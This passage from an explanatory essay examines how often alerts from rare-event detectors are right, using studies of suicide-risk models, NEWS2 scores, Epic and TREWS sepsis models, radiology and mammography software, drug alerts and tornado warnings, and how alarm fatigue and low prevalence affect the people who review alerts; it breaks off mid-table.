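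Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) reply most directly to the objection in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, where they calculated how high the PPV has to be. They simulated a population of US primary care patients in which everyone with a high score gets a short extra appointment, costing $76, and is then offered either a safety plan with follow-up phone calls or about twelve sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). A programme counted as cost-effective if it gained a year of life in full health for no more than $150,000.

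| | Follow-up calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Health-care cost per person | $96 | $1,088 |
| PPV needed, predicting attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed, predicting deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |

At 95% specificity, the existing models that Ross and colleagues examined had PPVs of 2% to 6% for suicide attempts and 0.1% to 0.3% for suicide deaths. All of them were accurate enough to justify the calls, and some were accurate enough to justify CBT. CBT requires a higher PPV because it costs eleven times as much as the calls, even though it works much better. Ross and colleagues note that doctors already act on risks this small in other areas of medicine. US guidelines recommend offering anticoagulants to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly stroke risk exceeds a threshold between 0.6% and 2%.

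At a required PPV of 0.07%, about 1,430 people get an appointment and calls for each one who would otherwise have died. That costs roughly $246,000, and since the calls prevent about one attempt in six, each death prevented costs around $1.4 million, ignoring the nonfatal attempts also prevented. Spending less per death prevented requires a better model. To justify the calls at a limit of $50,000 per healthy year, a model needs a sensitivity of 57% at 95% specificity, and the best model in the comparison reached 48%. If the interventions work half as well as assumed, the required PPVs double.

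That last possibility is serious, because the evidence for both interventions comes mostly from people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. When Ross and colleagues wrote, there was none for outpatients flagged by a model. They call for pilot studies and consider a large-scale rollout premature. The costs they count are mostly money and time, whereas the critics' complaint was about intrusion. They had no data on whether an unexpected call about suicide does harm, for instance through stigma. Both b and c in the formula are therefore uncertain. Ross and colleagues' requirement also applies to a programme as a whole, so a programme could meet it even if its least certain alerts would not meet it alone. Between the top 1% and the top 5% of specialist visits, the death rate of 0.17% is comfortably enough for calls but only just enough for CBT, and that comparison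 is rough because the patients and the follow-up periods differ.

An economic study of OxMIS, a tool that estimates suicide risk in people with severe mental illness, supports the same conclusion. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024) reports that using the tool in England with a 1% threshold could save money and slightly improve health. Such results apply only to models that work outside the data used to build them. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review from 2025, found that over 90% of models had never been tested on external data. Five had performed well in such a test, and the reviewers concluded that blanket criticism of the models' predictive performance is "not evidence-based", though there is even less support for trusting the models in general.

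Defenders of the alerts have a harder time showing how much they add to clinicians' own judgment. Cruz and colleagues examined 27 million outpatient visits at seven US health systems. Among specialist visits in the top 2% for predicted risk of a suicide attempt, 99% were by patients who, within the past year, had harmed themselves or had been to an emergency department or hospital with a mental health diagnosis. The researchers found this reassuring, because clinicians had feared that a model would send them to question patients with no history of trouble. But it also suggests that the alerts may add little, since a careful clinician would already worry about these patients.

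Still, about 3.3 million of the specialist visits were by patients with such an emergency visit in the past year, eleven times as many visits as the model placed in its top 2%. Clinics can't give all these patients intensive follow-up, so a model that ranks them could be useful even if it identifies no unexpected patients. Its usefulness depends on how many of the highest-ranked patients were already getting the calls or the therapy. Ross and colleagues assume the intervention has its full effect in everyone who accepts it. To the extent that patients already have such care, the PPV needed to justify an alert is higher than they calculated.

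## What happened when hospitals used alerts of this kind?

England has required its acute hospitals to use an early warning score for all adult patients since 2019, and hundreds of US hospitals run a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, an electronic health records company. These systems score so many patients that researchers can measure how often the alerts are right and how much work they create. It is harder to find out whether the alerts help patients, and fewer studies have examined this.

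### The NEWS2 score in Birmingham

The English score, NEWS2 (National Early Warning Score 2), combines six bodily measurements, such as pulse and blood pressure, into one number. Under its rules, a patient who scores 5 or more should be seen urgently by a clinician, and one who scores 7 or more by a team with critical care skills. Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, worked out what these rules would require of the 1,269-bed Queen Elizabeth Hospital in Birmingham. The hospital recorded NEWS2 but still based its alerts on an older score, so responses to NEWS2 hardly affected the results.

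The researchers took the first score from each patient's day in hospital, which gave them 258,678 scores. They counted a score as an event if the patient died or had an unplanned admission to intensive care within 24 hours. That happened after 580 scores, a prevalence of 0.22%. The prevalence was so low partly because the researchers left out patients for whom doctors had decided against resuscitation, who accounted for 943 of the 1,076 deaths outside intensive care.

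| Cutoff | Sensitivity | PPV | Number needed to evaluate | Alerts per 100 patients per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 66% | 0.7% | 141 | 20.8 |
| 5 or more | 46% | 1.9% | 52 | 5.3 |
| 7 or more | 26% | 4.0% | 25 | 1.5 |
| 10 or more | 9% | 8.3% | 12 | 0.2 |

At a cutoff of 10, NEWS2 has the same PPV as the detector in the running example, but it detects 9% of events instead of 90%. Over most of the range, each additional ten percentage points of sensitivity doubled the number of alerts and increased the number needed to evaluate by 50%.

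The extra alerts find fewer events per check than these averages suggest. Lowering the cutoff from 7 to 5 adds 9,969 alerts and finds 115 more events, or one per 87 checks. Lowering it to 4 adds another 12,691 alerts and finds only 50 more events, or one per 254 checks. The threshold probability applies to those last alerts, so a hospital that would accept 52 checks per event might well refuse to lower the cutoff to 4.

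At the official cutoff of 5, the NPV is 99.9%, even though the score misses 54% of events. The chance of an event is 1 in 446 for all patients and about 1 in 785 for unflagged patients. Clinicians still have to find the missed events through ward rounds and nurses' concerns, but responding to alerts takes them away from that work.

The time needed to answer alerts depends on how often staff measure patients. Staff in Birmingham recorded an average of 4.5 scores per patient per day. If every score of 5 or more triggered a visit, there would be 37.6 visits a day per 100 patients, or 12.3 with at most one visit per patient per day. Pankhurst and colleagues allowed an hour per visit, a figure from a Dutch surgical ward that they used only to show the scale. On that assumption, the hospital would need 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 patients to answer every alert, or 2.6 to answer at most one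 alert per patient per day. They advised against using the cutoff of 5 for all the hospital's inpatients.

They also found that the AUROC was 0.85 when they counted every score, but 0.78 when they counted only the first of the day. Staff take more measurements from patients they are already worried about, and recorded an average of nine scores in the day before an event. Counting every score therefore raises the AUROC by including many scores from patients whom staff have already noticed.

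### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so sepsis is an obvious target for alerts. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* gives the model's sensitivity as 33% and its PPV as 12%.

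The Epic model's PPV of 12% was higher than the 1.9% of NEWS2 because sepsis was about thirty times as common in this study as the events in Birmingham. An alert from the Epic model multiplied the odds of sepsis by only about 1.8, while a NEWS2 score of 5 or more multiplied the odds of death or intensive care by 8.8. The rarity of the events explains the low PPV of NEWS2, but the Epic model's PPV was low because its alerts carried little information.

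Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. According to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model's performance dropped sharply when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis.

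Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set the cutoff at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

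| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Specificity | PPV | Median warning before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 4.2 hours |

Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet MetroHealth's alerts were right more often because its false-positive rate was 4%, compared with 17% at Michigan. The cutoff needed for 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's cutoff could get a very different sensitivity. The NPV was 97% to 99%, but a model that never issued an alert would have had an NPV of 94% to 98%.

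The new version was better than the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, the old version had PPVs of 7% to 14%. The new version also did nearly as well when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of these orders, so many of them could have given staff new information.

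But the 60% sensitivity covers only cases that the model had a fair chance to catch. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored first-hour scores for patients without a blood count and excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis during that time. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If the excluded cases count as missed, the model caught about 54% of cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

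### What counts as one alert

The PPVs of 13% to 26% are for whole hospital visits, each counted as one case. But the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse who sees a high score wants to know whether sepsis is coming soon. Wong and colleagues therefore also treated each score as a separate prediction about the next 12 hours. The PPV fell to between 3% and 5%, so staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those left were false.

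In a 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues found a similar gap in 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals. The model ran silently, so its scores could not influence the staff, and the hospitals had not adjusted it to their own patients. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospitalizations, and the model had a sensitivity of 62% and an NPV of 98.5%. The PPV was 14.5% per hospitalization, or about six false alerts for every true one. Per prediction, it was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The AUROC was 0.86 per hospitalization and 0.62 per prediction.

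Part of the gap comes from how researchers usually score a hospitalization. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which leaves out any false alerts earlier in the stay. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. But those stays were short, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alert. A hospital that plans for six false alerts per true one could therefore get four times as many.

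The results by age show that a PPV calculated from overall sensitivity and specificity can be misleading. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of patients under 34 and 7.0% of those over 69. With the overall sensitivity of 62% and specificity of 87.6%, the PPV in the younger group would have been about 3%. The actual figure was 22.9%, higher than the 13.7% in the older group, where sepsis was ten times as common. Specificity was 99.2% in the younger patients and 67.8% in the older ones, who are presumably more likely to have abnormal readings for other reasons. The higher specificity in the younger patients came with a sensitivity of only 35%.

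Johns Hopkins's TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) produced far fewer false alerts. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, it raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital encounters, or about 7 per 100. Its sensitivity was 82%, and of the alerts that clinicians evaluated, 38% concerned patients with confirmed sepsis. One reason may be that, after clinicians' feedback, the version in use waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Waiting for stronger evidence ought to raise the PPV, but it also shortens the warning time. Because the patients and definitions differ, these figures don't prove that TREWS is better than Epic's second version.

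### Findings that radiologists overlook

Software that rereads scans can act as a safety net for a radiologist who still reads every scan as usual. The event to detect is then a finding that the radiologist missed. Missed findings are much rarer than the disease, so the PPV has to be recalculated for them.

Carey's *AI-driven triage alerts in the ED deemed 'effective safety net'* describes a French study presented at a conference in December 2025. The study covered 2,336 CT scans and 119 chest X-rays, read by 35 radiologists at three emergency radiology centres. The software looked for bleeding in the skull, blood clots in the lungs and collapsed lungs. It flagged 133 of 682 head scans, including 46 false positives, and missed 11 bleeds. That gives a sensitivity of 89%, a PPV of 65% and an NPV of 98%. About one head scan in seven showed bleeding, so it wasn't a rare finding in these patients.

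Radiologists had already seen most of what the software found. Across all three conditions, the software produced 1.5 false alerts a day and, every five days, caught one life-threatening finding that a radiologist had missed. There were therefore 7.5 false alerts per missed finding, which gives a PPV of about 12% if we ignore the alerts that agreed with the radiologist. The researchers considered this number of alerts acceptable. That seems reasonable, because even if each second look at a scan took five minutes, a hospital would need about 43 minutes of review for each dangerous finding it recovered.

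Breast cancer screening is a harder case. In *The Case of Missed Cancers*, Chorev, Shoshan and colleagues (2020) tested a system that raises an alert only if it classifies a mammogram as suspicious and the radiologist has judged it normal or benign. They used 2,638 past examinations, including 90 in which the radiologist had missed a cancer. That is a far higher proportion than a clinic would see, so they resampled the examinations to match the proportions in 69,149 ordinary cases.

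| Per 1,000 examinations | Mammogram only | Mammogram and ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the radiologist misses | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Alerts | 10.7 | 8.5 |
| Alerts that find a missed cancer | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| PPV | 5.9% | 3.2% |
| Alerts per missed cancer found | 17 | 32 |

With ultrasound, radiologists miss fewer cancers, so the system has fewer to find and its PPV drops by almost half.

On its own, the system detected 47% of all cancers at a specificity of 98.7%. If it had detected the same share of the cancers that radiologists missed, it would have found about 2.8 of the 5.9 missed per 1,000 mammograms, but it found 0.63, or 10.7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 23%, and even the upper end is only about half of 47%. This supports the suspicion that people and detectors tend to miss the same events.

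An expert who reviewed the 90 missed cancers could see only 35 of them on the original mammograms, even in hindsight. The system found 8 of those 35 and 3 of the other 55. Some of the missed cancers may have been impossible for any reader to detect on those mammograms.

If every alert led to a recall, the radiologists' sensitivity would rise from 77.9% to 80.3% and their specificity would fall from 96.4% to 95.3%. For each additional cancer found, the clinic would recall about 16 healthy women, who would face anxiety and further tests. A clinic could avoid most of these recalls by having a radiologist review the images again before recalling anybody, provided the radiologist dismissed the false alerts and kept the true ones.

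Chorev and colleagues also had five radiologists read 120 examinations. The system found four cancers that at least one radiologist had missed. It flagged only about two of the 84 cancer-free examinations, and these added no false alerts because every radiologist had already recalled those women. The lack of additional false alerts is less impressive than it sounds because the radiologists, who saw neither the earlier images nor the ultrasounds, recalled between 43% and 70% of the women without cancer.

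### An accurate alarm with no time to act

In intensive care, patients whose kidneys have failed may need continuous dialysis, which can also remove excess fluid. Removing fluid too quickly makes blood pressure fall, so staff want advance warning to slow the removal in time. The *hypotension prediction index* estimates the risk of such a fall from the shape of the pressure wave in an artery, on a scale from 1 to 100.

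Monard, Ferlay and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy*, tested the index on 40 patients in Lausanne over 1,243 hours. They calculated it afterwards, at 20-second intervals, so the staff never saw it. Three consecutive values of 85 or more counted as an alarm. An event was a minute of low blood pressure, a new or sharply increased dose of a drug to raise it, or a clinical sign that the patient was not tolerating the treatment. An alarm was correct if an event followed within 15 minutes.

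The index did very well by the usual measures. Its AUROC was 0.89, its sensitivity 99.7% and its NPV 99.9%. Its PPV was 54.7%, much higher than for any Epic or NEWS2 alert, partly because low blood pressure was common, at 11% of all readings.

The alarms would have been nearly useless to the staff. The median patient would have had 41 an hour, 23 of them false. The correct ones came an average of 103 seconds before the event, barely enough time to walk to the bed and change the settings. The average blood pressure at a correct alarm was 63.4 mmHg, already below the limit of 65 that defines low pressure. The index followed the current pressure almost perfectly, so it mostly repeated what an ordinary monitor already showed.

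The excellent sensitivity and NPV came from counting each long episode many times. Blood pressure changes little in 20 seconds, so a patient whose pressure stays low for half an hour counts as dozens of events, each preceded by dozens of alarms. Monard and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only *new* alarms and events, meaning those with no other of the same kind in the previous hour.

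| | All alarms and events | New alarms and events |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 65,801 | 147 |
| Events | 18,388 | 174 |
| Sensitivity | 99.7% | 19.4% |
| PPV | 54.7% | 22.4% |
| NPV | 99.9% | 87.6% |
| Average warning | 103 seconds | 259 seconds |

New alarms came only about once every eight and a half hours, so a device limited to them would not overwhelm staff. But it would miss four out of five new episodes and still give just over four minutes' warning. The NPV calculated from the study's counts, 87.6%, is also too low for staff to keep removing fluid just because there is no alarm. Monard and colleagues suggest that the original NPV might reassure staff, but add that the short warning limits its value.

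An alert can be made more accurate by delaying it until the event has practically begun. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* (Musy, Ausserhofer and colleagues, 2018) reviewed software that searches hospital records for triggers, which are signs of harm caused by treatment. The median prevalence of such harm across studies was 0.8%, yet the triggers had a median PPV of 40%. One trigger was the use of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, and its PPV ranged from 20% to 91% in five studies. A doctor who gives naloxone already suspects an overdose, so the trigger is useful for counting past harm but gives no warning.

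A longer time window raises the PPV too. When Wong and colleagues counted a high score from Epic's second model as correct if sepsis followed at any time during the hospital stay, one in every 4 to 8 high scores was correct, compared with one in every 21 to 35 when sepsis had to follow within 12 hours. The longer window didn't change the alerts, so a nurse responding to one was no more likely to find a patient about to develop sepsis. Such a score might be a good reason to put a patient on a watchlist, but a poor reason to start antibiotics at once. A PPV for a future event is hard to interpret without the time window and the typical time between alert and event.

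### Whether patients did better

Accuracy studies show how often an event follows an alert. An alert benefits the patient only if the staff hadn't already noticed the problem, they respond in time, and the treatment works. To measure the benefit, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians received alerts with similar patients whose clinicians didn't.

The studies of NEWS2 in Birmingham, Epic's second model, the scan-reading software and the hypotension index provide evidence about accuracy and workload, but they did not make this comparison. For early warning scores in general, Pankhurst and colleagues found little evidence that the responses the scores trigger improve survival. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of machine-learning alerts in emergency care, found that only 3 of its 11 studies examined what happened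 after the alerts.

One of the three was a randomised trial at a single hospital in Thailand. Of the sepsis patients in the alert group, 68% received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. Randomisation makes it likely that the alerts caused the difference. But giving antibiotics within an hour to about eight percentage points more patients may not measurably reduce deaths. Another of the three compared patients before and after a hospital introduced its alerts, so any difference it found could be due to other changes in care.

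The third was the main outcome study of TREWS. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics (HealthDay, 2022). In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than among the others. For patients whom the system had also flagged as high-risk, the adjusted difference was 4.5 points (Medical Xpress, 2022).

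The differences in deaths are large. But every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study estimates the effect of responding promptly to an alert and doesn't show what would have happened without one. Clinicians decided which alerts to answer quickly. They may have had more time on well-staffed wards, where patients do better anyway, or responded sooner when sepsis was easy to recognise. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, but only those they had measured. Several of them also had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which markets the technology.

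If prompt responses caused the whole difference, they would save one life for every 30 patients with sepsis. At a PPV of 38%, clinicians would have to answer about 80 alerts promptly to save one life, and probably more, since some correct alerts come after a patient has already received antibiotics. Few hospitals would consider 80 bedside checks too many for one life. If prompt responses caused only a tenth of the difference, saving one life would take about 800 checks, which could still be worthwhile.

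Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, uses an algorithm to find patients at risk of deterioration, and Pankhurst and colleagues report that 30-day mortality among these patients fell. The algorithm combines laboratory results and existing illnesses with the measurements used in scores like NEWS2. Its cutoff produced only 2.8 alerts a day per 100 patients, compared with the 12.3 that NEWS2 would have produced in Birmingham, even with a limit of one per patient per day. Specially trained nurses also reviewed the alerts remotely, which spared the ward staff most of the interruptions. The improvement therefore came from the algorithm and the nurses together, and a hospital that sent the same alerts straight to its wards might not see it.

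## How do people respond when most alerts are false?

An alert finds an event only if somebody looks at the case and recognises what is wrong, so the reviewer is part of the detector. Suppose that in the running example a reviewer checks every alert but recognises only 60% of the true ones:

```
combined sensitivity = detector's sensitivity × share of true alerts recognised
                     = 0.90 × 0.60 = 54%
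```

The detector misses 10 of the 46 unnoticed events, and the reviewer misses the other 36. Raising the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 99% would catch about five more events, while raising the share of correct alerts the reviewer recognizes from 60% to 90% would catch 27 more. If a correct alert is worth 50 needless checks, the reviewer's mistakes cut the net gain from about 3,500c to 1,665c.

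A reviewer can miss a true alert by never opening it or by opening it and wrongly dismissing it. Someone who opens 80% of the true alerts and recognises 75% of those as real catches 60% overall. Experiments on alarms mostly examine whether people respond, while experiments on visual search examine whether they recognise the target.

### Answering only some of the alarms

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the many false alarms in safety-critical workplaces to a fail-safe approach, in which designers set the threshold very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. Operators who get frequent false alarms may trust the system less and respond more slowly and less often, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. *Alarm fatigue* is a looser term that also covers the burden of answering so many alerts.

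Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true. If half the alarms were true, they responded to about half of them. The other 10% or so followed an all-or-none strategy.

This habit, called *probability matching*, is usually a poor strategy. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* gives the example of a light that is green 70% of the time and blue 30% of the time. Someone who always predicts green is right 70% of the time, but someone who predicts green on only 70% of trials and blue on the rest is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

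Alerts that look alike should likewise all be checked if the PPV is above the threshold probability and all be skipped if it is below. With a PPV of 8.3%, a reviewer who matched probabilities would open about 90 of the 1,089 alerts and find seven or eight events. The effective sensitivity would fall from 90% to about 7%, and 92% of the net gain would be lost. This extrapolation from a laboratory task is pessimistic because real reviewers usually know something about the case, so the alerts they open are more likely to be true than the ones they skip.

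Other experiments have given mixed results. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some driving-simulator studies found that drivers complied less with warning systems that gave more false alarms, but others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. One study found that drivers who ignored an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

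InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which participants received advice on whether to salt roads against ice. In one condition, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%), and in another, 38 of 56 were (68%). Participants in the second condition followed the advice less often and made worse decisions, though the effect was moderate. The second condition had both a lower PPV and eleven more recommendations, so the comparison doesn't show which difference led participants to follow the advice less often.

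### Relaxing when there is no alert

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines *reliance* as the tendency to accept the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Both terms describe behaviour that an observer can count without assuming anything about how much a person trusts the machine.

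*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007) explains that false alarms should reduce compliance with alerts and missed events should reduce reliance on the absence of alerts, and reports that the data tend to support this. Users of a rare-event detector see many false alarms but almost no misses. They may therefore learn to ignore its alerts and assume all is well when there are none, which is the worst combination for a safety system.

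In the earlier example, staff find 80 of the 100 events unaided and the detector flags 18 of the other 20, for a total of 98. If staff stopped looking at unflagged cases, the total would fall to 90. If they also checked alerts hurriedly instead of giving flagged cases their ordinary attention, and recognised only 60% of the true alerts, they would find 54 events, 26 fewer than they found without the detector.

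Those losses are hypothetical, but experiments show that people can rely too heavily on software. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested people who searched for rare cancers using software that marked suspicious areas. Participants missed far fewer cancers when the mark was in the right place, but the researchers concluded that they relied on the marks too much. Incorrect marks also led participants to report more cancers that weren't there than they did with no marks.

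### Missing what one seldom sees

Even people who look at every case overlook rare events. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the miss rates from the first experiments on this by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If a detector flagged 90% of events and people missed flagged events at those rates, overall sensitivity would be 84% and 63%, respectively.

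Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers watching for road hazards. Prevalence in such work can be very low. Screening mammography in North America finds cancer in only three or four of every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

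A person who reviews alerts sees only the flagged cases, so the relevant prevalence for this effect is the PPV. In the running example, 8.3% of flagged cases are true events, compared with 0.1% of all 100,000 cases. Reviewing the alerts should therefore be easier than searching every case, but 8.3% is still low.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People remained about as able to tell targets from other objects, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. The standardised shift was large, at 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). This shift raises misses and usually lowers false alarms, so a reviewer who becomes stricter will dismiss more false alerts but also more true ones.

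The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Most of the experiments used prevalences between 2% and 5%, close to NEWS2's PPVs of 1.9% and 4.0% at its two official cutoffs in Birmingham. Few used prevalences below 1%. Expertise made no significant difference, so hiring experienced reviewers may not solve the problem.

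The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the effect in workplaces where feedback is scarce. Whether that applies to alerts depends on how soon people learn if an alert was false. A nurse who finds a healthy patient at the bedside learns at once, much like a participant in those experiments. A radiologist who dismisses a mark on a scan may not learn for months whether that was correct.

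In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation. They had 60 people search for targets at a prevalence of 10% or 50%, and attribute most misses of the rare targets to lapses of attention. If this is right, asking reviewers to lower their standard of evidence will not help much when they are not paying attention.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased detection, which was to interrupt the low-prevalence work with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they had made people more willing to report a target.

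### Drug alerts that doctors override

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software may warn of an interaction, an unsuitable dose or a worrying laboratory result. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Carli, Fahrni and colleagues) reviewed 17 studies of such alerts. It put most PPVs between 20% and 40%, although at least six of the studies in its table include a value below 10%, and the lowest overall value is 1.4%. Alerts that used more information about the patient generally did better.

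Doctors override most drug safety alerts. Carli and colleagues cite an earlier review that found override rates between 49% and 96%, and a Taiwanese study in which doctors overrode 91.5% of about 11,000 drug interaction alerts. Doctors ought to override false alerts, so a high override rate doesn't necessarily show alarm fatigue, though it is often taken as a measure of it. At a PPV of 20%, a doctor who made no mistakes would override 80% of alerts.

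An override rate becomes worrying when it exceeds the share of alerts that are false, because doctors must then be overriding some true ones. If 20 out of 100 alerts are true and doctors override 96, they heed only four, so they must have overridden at least 16 of the 20 true alerts, or 80%. If they override 49, they could have heeded anywhere from none to all 20 of the true alerts. Hospitals would learn more by having a second person review a random sample of overridden alerts and count the true ones.

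Carli and colleagues assumed that low PPV explains why doctors override most alerts, but their review did not test this. They also list other causes, such as poor screen design, disagreement with the guidelines, lack of time and doctors' confidence in their own knowledge. In one study they mention, doctors who received alerts took 1.6 days longer to stop a harmful treatment than doctors who didn't. They suspect alarm fatigue caused the delay, but the result only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.049) and could be due to chance.

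### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service publishes a *false-alarm ratio*, the share of its tornado warnings that no tornado follows. The ratio, which equals 1 minus the PPV, is about 75% nationally, so the PPV is about 25%. Because the ratio varies from place to place, researchers can compare how people fare in places with high and low ratios.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, after controlling for other influences, including tornado intensity and warning length. But the study used casualty records and did not observe whether people took shelter, so areas with many false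 alarms may have been more dangerous for some reason the model left out.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people, within a month of the event, what they had done during a recent warning. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have taken shelter or any other protective action. The link was weak, with a correlation of −0.20 between the ratio and taking shelter, and the researchers urged significant caution in interpreting it.

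*Cry Wolf Effect?*, by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, reports four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

This is weaker evidence against a cry-wolf effect than one would expect from the sample size. The average respondent's county had only about 12.6 warnings in five years, so a single confirmed tornado could change its false-alarm ratio by eight percentage points. The ratios were also clustered at the high end, averaging 87% to 88%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. A modest effect would be hard to detect with such a noisy measure and so little variation.

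Both surveys, however, cast doubt on the simplest cry-wolf explanation, that people notice most warnings are false and stop responding. Respondents in the Southeast estimated that 39% of their local warnings were false, less than half the actual figure, and their estimates were unrelated to their county's ratio. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, and the actual ratio did not predict the rating after controlling for other factors. False alarms might still erode trust even if people can't say how common they are, but neither survey shows this.

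People may also forgive a false alarm if the warning seemed reasonable at the time. The largest group in Trainor and colleagues' survey defined a false alarm as a justified warning of something that then didn't happen, while 35% defined it as a warning issued without good cause. Lim and colleagues found that false alarms left people feeling more relief and gratitude and no more anger. About 58% said that after a false alarm they would be more likely to follow future warnings, although 38% said they would second-guess them. These stated intentions may not predict how people respond to the next warning.

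Repeated alarms without an obvious cause may damage trust more. A resident of the town of Carnation, where a siren had sounded falsely many times, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. She knew that waiting was probably the wrong decision, but she no longer trusted the siren.

### What a designer can conclude

The PPV is the share of alerts that are true, so probability matchers respond to about that share of alerts. It is also the prevalence of real events among the alerts a reviewer checks, which affects how many of those events the reviewer recognises. Running a detector on 200,000 similar cases instead of 100,000 would leave the PPV unchanged but double the number of alerts and the work of responding to them.

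Responding to false alerts takes time from other tasks. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that false alerts can increase mental workload and damage a system's credibility, and that people perform worse when two tasks compete for the same mental resources. Even at the same PPV, sixteen calls a day on a hospital ward might create this problem, while a tornado warning two or three times a year hardly does.

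How much time the alerts take depends on their number multiplied by the length of a check. Suppose one person has 45 hours to deal with the 1,089 alerts in the running example, and has no way to tell which are most urgent:

| Length of a check | Alerts checked | Highest possible combined sensitivity |
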